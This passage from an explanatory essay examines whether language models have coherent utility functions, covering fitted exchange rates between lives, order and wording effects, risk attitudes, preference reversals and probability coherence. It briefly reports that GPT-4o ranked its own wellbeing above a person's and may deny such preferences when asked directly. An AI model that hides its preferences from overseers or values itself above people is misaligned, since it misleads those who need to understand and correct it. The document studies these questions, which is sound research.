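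Asking about all 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes would have been expensive, so the researchers asked about 8,965. They began with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared twice, and fitted provisional utilities. In each later round they mostly added pairs whose provisional utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, then refitted the utilities. This reduces the number of questions needed, because a model's choice between outcomes with very different utilities is easy to predict and adds little information. They tested the fit on other pairs, chosen at random. With a smaller set, researchers can ask about every pair. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, with ten answers for each pair.

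The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome's utility follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If the utilities of x and y vary independently, the model's chance of picking x depends on the gap between the means, divided by their combined spread:

$$P(\text{picks } x) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

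where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose a kayak has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 0.64, and a coffee mug has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.36. The square root of the summed variances is then 1, and the model chooses the kayak with probability Φ(0.6), or about 73%. If both variances were four times as large, the probability would fall to Φ(0.3), or about 62%. A computer adjusts all 1,000 means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fixes every variance at 1 and fits only the means, from 12,500 comparisons among 500 items.

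In either version, the outcome with the higher mean always has more than a 50% chance of being chosen. The formula therefore can't describe a model that usually prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. If a language model's preferences often formed cycles like this, the fitted utilities would predict its choices badly.

### How well a single scale fits

In 92.0% of the held-out pairs, the fitted utilities correctly predicted which outcome GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would choose more often. Mazeika and colleagues report that the probability of a cycle among three random outcomes fell below 1% in the largest models. For GPT-4o, they give the logarithm of this probability as −1.61, which is about 2.5%.

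Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, were more decisive, had fewer preference cycles, and had utility functions that fit their choices better. On average, GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer to a question 90.3% of the time.

The NeurIPS version of the study added a comparison with random answers, for which the fitted utilities predicted only 50.3% of held-out pairs. The random answers had an average confidence of 58.7% rather than 50%, because 20 coin tosses rarely split evenly. So GPT-4o wasn't answering at random. But this is a weak test, because many randomly chosen pairs are easy. Any system that ranks cures above disasters and large gifts above small ones will get most of those right.

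Chance probably explains some of the 8% of pairs that the utilities predicted incorrectly. If a model has a 55% chance of choosing one of two outcomes, it will choose the other more often in about a quarter of all sets of 20 answers. Other errors may be choices that no single ranking explains.

### Lotteries, activations and open questions

A Thurstonian utility function measures the distance between two outcomes by how consistently the model chooses one over the other. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function measures that distance using choices between lotteries. The two scales can differ, so Mazeika and colleagues tested whether they agree.

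They added lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and found the utility of each lottery by asking the model to compare it with other options. Suppose $100 has a utility of 0.4 and $0 has a utility of −0.8. The lottery should have a utility of −0.2, the average of the two, so if the fit puts it at 0.1, the error is 0.3. The average error was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for example when comparing the news that a Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election with news about individual candidates. Even the best models had average errors of roughly 0.3 on the lotteries with stated probabilities, on a scale where most utilities lie between −3 and 3.

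Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes on some open models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, trained here to predict the mean and variance of an outcome's utility. The probes predicted choices little better than chance in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but almost as well as the fitted utilities in one with 70 billion.

This is some of the study's best evidence for the fixed-utility view. The probes work on one outcome at a time, so the model has the information before it has anything to compare the outcome with. However, a probe might be detecting how pleasant an outcome sounds, or how most people would rate it. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information when it chooses, so Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's activations as well as reading them.

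Another experiment replaced the lettered options with open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. The two ways of asking therefore often give the same answer, but this doesn't show that the utilities guide a model's actions, because the model had no reason to think any painting was really in danger.

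More capable models also had more similar utilities, perhaps because their training data overlapped. Mazeika and colleagues then added outcomes in which the model would later reverse one of its current preferences. More capable models tended to give lower utilities to reversals of their stronger preferences. But a model could prefer stability even if its other preferences changed with every prompt.

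### Retraining a model's utilities

If a model has undesirable utilities, its developers might try to replace them. Mazeika and colleagues tried this with a simulated citizens' assembly. They drew profiles of Americans from census data, assigned each person to a political party at random, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play six citizens for each question. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to choose each of two options as often as the simulated citizens did.

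The smaller model agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. Its political preferences also moved away from the cluster that contained most other models.

Most outcomes in the test questions had also appeared in training, because the whole set of 12,746 questions used only 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 68 questions, most of them in the training set. The experiment therefore shows that the model could apply its new ranking to new pairs, but it is weaker evidence about outcomes the model had never seen in training. In answers to open questions, the model named its top-ranked option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards, so the new utilities predicted these answers slightly less well than the old ones.

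Either view of utility can explain the result. Training may have replaced one fixed utility function with another, or it may have changed how the model works out an answer to this kind of question.

### How a small gap becomes a large exchange rate

The study's most widely repeated claim is that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues derived this ratio from the fitted utilities of outcomes that saved different numbers of people from different countries, rather than by asking GPT-4o for it.

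For each good X, such as American lives, they fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities N:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Here a is how quickly utility rises with quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit. To find an exchange rate, we set the utilities of two goods equal. If both have the same a, then

$$a \ln N_X + b_X = a \ln N_Y + b_Y \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{N_X}{N_Y} = \exp\left(\frac{b_Y-b_X}{a}\right)$$

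Suppose a is 0.5 and saving one Japanese person has a utility 1.15 higher than saving one American. The exchange rate is then exp(1.15/0.5) = exp(2.3), or about 10 Americans to 1 Japanese person.

A gap of 1.15 is fairly modest. If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the model saves the Japanese group over an American group of the same size 87% of the time. When Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to newer models, the high- and low-ranked outcomes they paired differed by 2.18 on average.

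The same gap can also produce very different rates, as the table shows.

| Utility gap | Rate if a = 0.25 | Rate if a = 0.5 | Rate if a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 0.60 | 11 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 1.15 | 99 | 10 | 3.2 |

When a is small, the model's choices hardly depend on how many people an option saves. An exchange rate of 99 to 1 may therefore result from this insensitivity to numbers rather than from a strong preference for one nationality.

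If a differs between the goods, the exchange rate depends on the quantity. For example, if American lives have a = 0.5 and b = 0, and Japanese lives have a = 0.6 and b = 1, one Japanese life is worth about 7 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives are worth about 1,860, or nearly 19 each. Mazeika and colleagues combined comparisons in both directions to get one rate for each pair of goods, and they left out goods whose utilities didn't fit the curve well.

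A rate of 10 to 1 is simple to check. If the rate is right, a model asked to choose between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person should pick each about half the time. If it nearly always saves the ten, the fitted curves are misleading.

GPT-4o's other exchange rates placed Nigerian lives highest and American lives lowest among the eleven countries shown, equated about ten Christian lives with one atheist life, and ranked the model's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked about them directly. These exchange rates don't establish what it would do in a real emergency.

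Later studies also found unequal exchange rates in newer models, though not always in the same direction. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* (Arctotherium, October 2025) used a similar method and found only one roughly egalitarian model. The rates for "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" were far apart, although the two phrases describe the same people. This suggests that some of these utilities depend on how an outcome is worded rather than on the outcome itself. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that a DeepSeek model ranked saving 1,000 Christians above saving 1,000 atheists, the opposite of GPT-4o's order. It also ranked saving 60 giraffes above saving one human.

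### What averaging over option order hides

Models often favour one of the letters that label the options. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A whichever option came first. But it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000.

Mazeika and colleagues think that GPT-4o always answered A at $3,000 because it was indifferent between the options. Averaging over the two orders gives each option 50%, which is how a Thurstonian model represents indifference. As evidence, they show that, across many models, utilities predict held-out choices much better with this averaging than without it.

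That improvement is weak evidence that the model is indifferent between the outcomes. Averaging removes an influence unrelated to the outcomes, so it should improve the fit whatever causes that influence. A model might prefer the car, but less strongly than it favors the letter A.

The car example is better evidence, but it doesn't show how wide the range of indifference is. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose the money at $3,100. If it kept answering A at $2,500 and $4,000, it would have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function could represent that. Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign that preferences are becoming complete, but they didn't run this test.

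Averaging can also distort the distances between utilities. Suppose both outcomes in a pair have a variance of 0.5, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 2. The next table shows the effect on a pair with a small gap in utility and a pair with a large gap.

| Actual gap | Better option chosen when first | Better option chosen when second | Average | Gap implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
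| 0.5 | 99% | 7% | 53% | 0.08 |
| 3.0 | Nearly 100% | 84% | 92% | 1.41 |

The better option still wins in both pairs, so the ranking doesn't change. But the ratio of the larger gap to the smaller one appears to rise from six to about eighteen, which affects exchange rates because they depend on the sizes of the gaps. The problem should be less serious in the largest models, where order effects are rarer.

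### Letting the model decline to choose

A model that must choose A or B can't answer that the two outcomes are equally good or that its choice depends on the details. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models both options. When asked for their preferences directly, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Some, such as Qwen-3-8B, mostly answered that it depends. A forced choice could make both "equally good" and "it depends" appear as a 50% preference or a slight lean, even though they mean different things.

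*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) applied the same idea to the claim about nationalities. GPT-4o rated its preference between saving people from different countries, either on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint or on a four-point scale without one. Its ratings gave the lives equal value when the scale had a midpoint, but the ranking of countries reappeared when it didn't.

Mazeika replied to similar criticism online by pointing out that economists often use forced choices, and that a random utility model correctly records a 50–50 split as indifference. This is a good answer for a model that splits evenly when it has no preference, but it doesn't explain GPT-4o's answers about nationality. GPT-4o chose the neutral answer when it was offered one, but consistently favoured some countries when it wasn't.

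Defenders of the fixed-utility view can argue that developers have trained GPT-4o to give the neutral answer and that the forced choice reveals what it really prefers. On the constructive view, the forced choice makes GPT-4o use a tie-breaker, and it uses the same one each time. The tie-breaker may be weak. If GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should give the neutral answer when comparing one Japanese life with ten American lives, not when the numbers are equal.

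### Noise that isn't random

A Thurstonian model treats all variation in the answers as random variation around a fixed mean utility for each option. But when a language model answers without reasoning, the only intended source of randomness is the sampling of the answer letter. Changes in wording or order change the probabilities from which that letter is sampled, often in a predictable direction.

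*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* found that several hidden rankings explain choices better than one, so at least some of the apparent noise has a pattern. Suppose a model ranks policies by cost after one wording and by fairness after another. If a researcher pools the answers, a cheap policy and a fair one may each win half the time, and the model will appear indifferent between them even though it has a clear preference under each wording.

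Mazeika and colleagues checked how their sampling settings affected the results. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the fitted means at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. The number of answers for each question made more difference in GPT-4o.

One critic who re-ran the released code found that GPT-4o-mini's choice probabilities could change between calls with an identical prompt. In a choice between receiving $30 and saving a life, the model sometimes had about a 60% chance of taking the money and sometimes about a 90% chance of saving the life. It tended to keep one set of probabilities for several calls in a row. Mazeika replied that he hadn't seen this problem and that repeated runs gave nearly identical exchange rates.

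The critic also noticed that the fitted utilities sometimes ranked a smaller sum of money above a larger one, such as $600,000 above $800,000. Mazeika attributed this to noise and the limited number of pairs, and said that sums of money were mostly in the right order when the team asked about every pair. A few misplaced sums have little effect on the overall ranking, but they matter more for an exchange rate, where an error of 0.3 in a utility gap changes the rate by a factor of 1.8 if a is 0.5.

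### Whose values the utilities describe

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that the utilities belong to the model. Mazeika and colleagues told a Llama model that it was a particular politician, asked it the same kind of questions and fitted utilities to its answers. The simulated Bernie Sanders's utilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's, but only 0.13 with the simulated Donald Trump's. One model could therefore produce several orderly sets of utilities, depending on who the prompt told it to be.

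When the prompt names nobody, the model may likewise be answering as the helpful assistant its developers trained it to play. One commenter on the study suggested that small models might have much the same picture of the assistant's preferences as large ones but express it less reliably. Coherence would then rise with scale because the answers become less noisy, without any new values emerging.

Others replied that the probes are evidence against this, since they also work better in larger models. But larger models have more activations to search, and may represent almost everything more clearly. To show that the improvement is specific to utility, researchers would need to compare these probes with probes for unrelated properties, such as an object's age or size.

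The assistant's preferences may still matter more than any others a model could express, if the model plays the assistant in nearly all of its work. But those preferences would be stable only as long as the model stays in that role.

### New wording and time to reason

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed stable under changes that shouldn't matter. They translated the questions into other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, rephrased them, changed their punctuation and spelling, and replaced the option labels A and B with others. They also placed the questions after long, unrelated software engineering work. The utilities before and after each change were highly correlated, while randomly generated utilities were not.

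These checks are good evidence that the general ranking is stable under small changes. They are weaker evidence about exchange rates, because a correlation across many different outcomes depends mostly on the large gaps between good and bad ones. Moving two countries 0.65 closer together on a scale from −3 to 3 would barely affect the correlation, but with a = 0.5 it would reduce an exchange rate by a factor of 3.7.

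The critic who re-ran the code found a change of about this size. In the original wording, one option saves some people and the other saves some other people. The critic's version also stated that the people in the option the model didn't choose would die. Here are the results for GPT-4o:

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
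| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The countries and religions in these results stayed in the same order, but the differences between them shrank.

Mazeika replied that the original prompt has the model compare two pieces of news, each against the state of the world the model already assumes. If the prompt also mentions deaths, it describes different states of the world, so the utilities should change somewhat. The NeurIPS version lists the assumed starting point as a limitation. For example, a model that assumes a cure for cancer already exists might assign low utility to news of one.

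This argument supports the fitted utilities but weakens the claim about lives. If GPT-4o was comparing news, its answers may partly reflect what it infers from the news about each country, and 6.2 isn't simply the value it assigns to a Japanese life. In the same exchange, Mazeika argued that the wording "who would otherwise die", which the team used in one version of the experiment, makes clear that the model can save only one group. The critic doubted that the published results came from that version.

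The models in the study had to answer immediately with a letter. In a larger concession, Mazeika said that letting them reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to 1, and agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. Mazeika compared the immediate and reasoned answers to people's fast and slow thinking, and suggested that how highly a model rates an outcome depends on how much computation it can use to evaluate it. The team planned to add these results to the study, but the NeurIPS version doesn't include them, so the size of the effect remains unclear.

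A defender of the fixed-utility view could say that the quick answers contain a bias and that reasoning removes it, as Savage thought he had corrected an error when he rewrote the Allais gambles. The constructive view fits Mazeika's description better, since the model's valuation depends on what it considers before answering. Researchers could test the two views by starting with several wordings that produce different exchange rates, then increasing how long the model reasons about each. If the rates still differ, reasoning isn't uncovering one fixed set of values. If they all approach 1, reasoning may have uncovered the model's values, or the model may be applying a learned rule that all lives count equally. The test would work better with goods that no such rule covers, like a kayak and a coffee mug.

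## Whether one utility function fits different questions and menus

Mazeika and colleagues fitted most of their utilities to choices between two outcomes. If a model has a single utility function, that function should also fit its answers when the menu includes a third option, when the model has to name a price, or when the wording changes. Researchers have mostly run these tests on investments and travel bookings, where returns and prices make the answers easy to compare.

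### Why the answers to one prompt always form a ranking

Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax is a random utility model by giving each token i the total utility

$$U_i = u_i(x) + \tau\,\varepsilon_i$$

where u_i(x) is its logit, τ is the temperature and ε_i is noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below z is exp(−exp(−z)). Token i has the highest total if, for every other token j, ε_j is less than (u_i − u_j)/τ + ε_i. Multiplying these probabilities together and averaging over ε_i, with t standing for exp(−ε_i), gives

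$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j \exp\!\left(\frac{u_j-u_i}{\tau}\right)$$

and 1/K is the softmax formula. A Thurstonian model has the same structure but uses normally distributed noise.

The proof alone is no evidence that a model has preferences, because it holds for every prompt. If someone asks for the capital of France, the logit of "Paris" also counts as a utility.

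Each option in a prompt has one logit, and ranking the options by logit always gives a transitive order. Cycles can only appear across prompts, so researchers have to compare a model's answers to separate prompts to learn whether it has a stable ranking.

### Choices between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster had 12 models choose between pairs of portfolios by replying with a single letter. The portfolios had expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the labels, and took half the difference between the two log-odds of answering A. Suppose a portfolio's advantage adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing it, and the letter A adds 2 to the log-odds of answering A. The log-odds of answering A are then 3 when the better portfolio is option A and 1 when it is option B. Half the difference is 1, the portfolio's advantage, because the letter's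 effect cancels. If the letter adds the same amount in both orders, this method doesn't distort the gaps between utilities, whereas Mazeika and colleagues' averaging of percentages does.

The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 12 models, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Favouring a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
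| Transitivity | No cycles across separate prompts | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Equal chances for two identical portfolios | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Unchanged odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 | 0.920 |

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku scored below 0.95 on transitivity. But nine of the models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, meaning they picked the same one of two identical portfolios more than 95% of the time.

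Buchanan and Foster's results for the seven open models suggest that this position bias matters, although they argue that it is harmless because the portfolio is the same whichever letter the model picks. Position never decided the choice in the 1,260 pairs where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42% when the portfolios had equal fitted utility.

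The independence scores are harder to interpret. The score is 2/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the change in log-odds that the third portfolio causes. A score of 0.920 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2. A score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15, which is enough to turn an even chance into 94%. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, and Gemma 4, a Google model, had the lowest.

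However, this score penalizes models that choose decisively. An extra percentage point of expected return changes Gemma 4's log-odds by about 1.48, but Llama's by only 0.039. Dividing each model's d by these numbers converts the third portfolio's effect into percentage points of return, roughly 2 for Gemma 4 and roughly 4 for Llama. These figures are imprecise because each score is an average over many menus, but Llama may have less stable valuations than Gemma 4 despite having the best score.

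### Attitudes to risk

To summarize each model's choices, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011.

A cautious portfolio might have a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a bold one 10% and 30%. The bold portfolio's return is 5 percentage points higher, but its σ² + μ² is 1,000 instead of 125. A model is indifferent between them if β is 5/875, or about 0.0057. The estimated β for GPT-4o is 0.007, so its fitted utility function gives the cautious portfolio a higher utility. The estimate for GPT-4o mini is 0.004, so the bold portfolio has a higher utility under its function.

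If β describes the model, it shouldn't depend on the prompt's wording. Buchanan and Foster tried two other prompts with the same numbers, a bare list and a paraphrase.

| Model | Original wording | Bare list | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

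Gemma 4 would take the bold portfolio under all three wordings. Llama 3.1 8B would take the cautious one under the original wording, take the bold one under the bare list, and be almost indifferent under the paraphrase. A researcher who used only the original prompt would have called Llama one of the most risk-averse models in the study.

Letting models explain their reasoning first didn't remove the position bias. Of the four small models that Buchanan and Foster tested, three became more biased towards the first option. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds. If two portfolios were equally good, its chance of choosing the first would rise from 54% to 93%. The fourth model switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second. Estimates of β fell in two models and rose in two.

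The 12 models are all fairly old by now, and in the main experiment they answered without reasoning. Newer models may be more consistent.

### Training a model to follow a chosen utility function

Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular attitude to risk. For each pair of portfolios, they calculated the log-odds that the target utility function implied, then adjusted the model's weights to bring its own log-odds closer to them. They trained one version with a target β of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and another with a target of 0.0045. On pairs that the models hadn't seen, the estimates of β were 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both are close to their targets, although the differences are several times larger than the standard errors.

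Success on pairs doesn't guarantee consistent choices from larger menus. An earlier training method matched the target log-odds for pairs but didn't train the model on menus of three. The resulting models met both targets, and the utility function explained over 99% of the variation in their log-odds. But their independence scores were only 0.587 and 0.355, compared with 0.920 for the model before any training. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for changing the odds when a worse option appeared, which raised the scores to 0.800 and 0.948.

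So a developer can give a model a utility function for pairs of portfolios, but keeping its choices the same in larger menus takes separate training. The experiment didn't test whether the new attitude to risk carries over to other kinds of decision, such as insurance.

### Stated values and stated trade-offs

People's preference reversals appear most clearly when researchers compare choices with prices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford and colleagues ran a similar test on six language models with two types of question, both answered in dollars. The model reads a short description of a user, such as someone who mainly wants a low nightly price. It then estimates either the most the user would pay for an item, or how much the price of one of two offers would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

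If one offer is item x, with a dollar value U(x) and a price p, and the other is item y, with a value U(y) and a price q, then the answer to the second type of question should be

$$\text{trade-off} = [U(y)-q] - [U(x)-p]$$

A positive answer means that the user prefers y and would still accept it at a higher price.

Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay up to $200 for one hotel and $260 for another. The first costs $150, which is $50 below the user's limit, and the second costs $220, which is $40 below, so the user should prefer the first by $10. But when the model compares the two offers directly, it estimates that the second could cost $15 more before the user would be indifferent. The two results differ by $25 and lead to different recommendations.

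Ford and colleagues look for the dollar values that come closest to all of a model's answers. In this example, the best-fitting values are about $192 and $268, which miss each of the three answers by about $8. With these values, the second hotel is the better offer by about $7, although the first was better according to the model's stated values. Someone who saw only the fitted values would not know that the model had given conflicting advice.

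The test had 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, and each model answered every question 15 times in separate conversations. The questions formed nine groups, each with one user description and one kind of item. For each group, Ford and colleagues simulated answers from a model with a single set of values and the same amount of noise, then checked how often a single set of values fitted the simulated answers as badly as it fitted the real ones. All six models failed the test, five of them in all nine groups and Qwen 3.6 27B in four.

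Ford and colleagues also compared the two types of question directly on 48 pairs of offers. The next table shows how often the answers differed by more than chance could easily explain and how often they clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Answers differ | Preferred offer reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
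| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen may look the most consistent here only because its answers were noisier, which makes conflicts harder to detect. Its answers were further from the best-fitting values than any other model's for both flights and hotels.

For flights and apartments, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price, which would rarely matter to a traveller. For hotels it was 19% to 45%. The hotel questions were unusual because they combined three star ratings with three prices, so they included a half-star room for $1,000 a night. The hotel fit also had only three values to explain 23 answers, while the flight fit had 19 values for 38 answers.

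A model's answers to questions of the same type can also conflict. If a model compares offer A with B and then B with C, the two trade-offs should add up to its direct comparison of A with C. Depending on the model, 6% to 69% of these sums detectably differed from the direct comparison, though the differences rarely reversed which offer the model preferred. In a smaller test, Ford and colleagues divided one change, such as a longer flight, into steps. GPT-OSS 120B's average error rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen.

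A constant bias in the stated values can't explain their conflicts with the trade-offs, because it would cancel when we subtract one value from another. A defender of the fixed-utility view has a better explanation in the user's budget. If the user in the example can't spend more than $260, the model can't state a higher value for the second hotel, however good it is, but the direct comparison could still reveal the difference. Ford and colleagues assume that a dollar is worth the same at every price, which isn't true under a strict budget.

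The models were also judging what somebody else would want. A description like "price is my main priority" fits many utility functions, so the model has to assume the rest each time it answers. The conflicting answers are good evidence that these assumptions change from question to question. They are only indirect evidence about the model's own preferences, which could be consistent even if its judgments about another person's are not.

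### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

Researchers can also infer dollar values from a model's choices instead of asking for them. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) had three models choose between rooms in a Hong Kong hotel for a user they knew nothing about. The rooms differed in price and six other features, such as the view and access to the hotel club. The study used 240 choices to estimate the weight each model gave each feature. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of one dollar gives the model's willingness to pay for it.

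All three models valued club access more than hotel guests did in an earlier survey. The guests valued it at HK$437, Gemini 3.1 Pro at HK$849, GPT-4o at HK$1,349 and Llama 3.3 70B at HK$1,874. But the prompt described the club at length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails. When Reusens and colleagues removed these details, the models' values fell by about half. When they added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view, the value of the view roughly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two.

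These changes alter the offer as well as the wording, since a club that serves breakfast is better than one that may not. Swapping the order of the two rooms is a cleaner test. When the order was swapped, GPT-4o's estimated value for a harbour view rose from HK$116 to HK$365 and Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193, while Gemini's hardly changed. The HK$116 estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so some of GPT-4o's change may be chance. Paraphrasing also affected Gemini less than the others.

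Telling the models about the user had much larger effects. When the user was on a business trip and the company was paying, Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the weight a model gives to price, so a model that gives price almost no weight will have an enormous willingness to pay for anything it likes. The figure is therefore not evidence of a strong desire for club access. The change also doesn't violate procedure invariance, since a good assistant should spend more freely when the user doesn't have to pay.

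The prompt in *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) describes no user and tells the model that it is booking a room in New York City, so the choices are better evidence about the models' own default preferences. Kireyev gave 28 models 3,600 choices among real hotels and listed the hotels in each choice in two orders. Five models picked the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, so Kireyev didn't estimate preferences for them.

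Among the others, more capable models chose more consistently, but their preferences didn't lean in any particular direction. At a price of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for one more point on a ten-point review score. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini would pay $222, and the still smaller Nano $500.

Kireyev then changed the format for six of the models, for instance by listing the price first or asking for reasoning before the answer. In almost every case, the models still favoured lower prices and better reviews, and their ranking by willingness to pay was broadly similar. Kireyev concludes that the format changes how decisively a model chooses and the resulting dollar values, but not the direction of its preferences.

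This is right only if "which way" means that cheaper and better-reviewed hotels are preferred. Willingness to pay for a review point is the weight on reviews divided by the weight on price, so it stays the same if a model starts to choose twice as sharply and both weights double. Phi-4 Mini's willingness to pay fell from $1,020 to $147 when it reasoned first, so the weight of price relative to reviews must have risen about sevenfold. Its fitted utilities without reasoning rank a $550 hotel above an otherwise identical $250 one with a review score one point lower, while those with reasoning rank the cheaper hotel higher.

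Kireyev also tested whether utilities fitted to choices between pairs of hotels could predict choices from menus of five. The hotel with the highest fitted utility was the one chosen 42% to 52% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The chosen hotel was among the top two predictions 66% to 84% of the time. The utilities therefore carry over to larger menus, but the top prediction is wrong about half the time.

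### Whether stated probabilities fit together

Expected utility also requires probabilities, and a model might have stable utilities but construct new beliefs for each question. A simple check is to ask separately for the probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) applies this check to language-model agents that simulate people's opinions.

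Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, developed a more thorough test. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock, divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, and asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that these ranges can form. They asked each question in a separate conversation, then calculated the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting at the model's probabilities.

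In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to only 0.7833. A trader who bought a third of a $1 ticket on each narrow range and sold a third of a ticket on the wide range would make about 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

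A gap like this can change a decision even if the utilities stay the same. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure outcome with utility 0.80 and a bet with utility 1 if the return falls between −1 and 1, and utility 0 otherwise. It should take the bet if it uses the direct answer of 0.8167, but refuse if it adds up the two parts.

The probabilities could all be made coherent by changing each one by no more than the guaranteed profit, and no smaller limit would be enough. This limit averaged 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and about 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones also tended to be more accurate.

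Andrews and Sarkar tested what affects GPT-OSS-120B's coherence. Irrelevant remarks from the user, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made its answers less coherent. Some remarks raised the guaranteed profit tenfold. The largest increases came when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The model gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random variation wasn't the main problem.

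When Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the incoherence almost disappeared. On the fixed-utility view, seeing the events together may help the model correct errors in beliefs it already has. But Ariely and colleagues found that people can make a series of answers consistent with an arbitrary first one, and a model could do the same when it sees all the questions. Researchers could test these explanations by adding different irrelevant remarks to the full list and checking whether the model gives the same coherent set of probabilities each time.

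In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested newer models on a different rule, the law of total probability. Suppose a model thinks a news source has a 60% chance of being careful, and that the source's latest claim has a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. The model should then give the claim an overall probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. Potash asked for each of these numbers separately and measured the gap between the model's direct answer for the overall probability and the one calculated from its other answers.

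The average gap was 1.5 percentage points (0.08 in log-odds) for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 points (0.12) for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average gap of 0.37 in log-odds, slightly more than if it had answered 80% instead of 74% in the example. Gaps were small when the records stated every number and the task was a simple calculation. They were largest for some models when the evidence was verbal and the claim had several linked parts.

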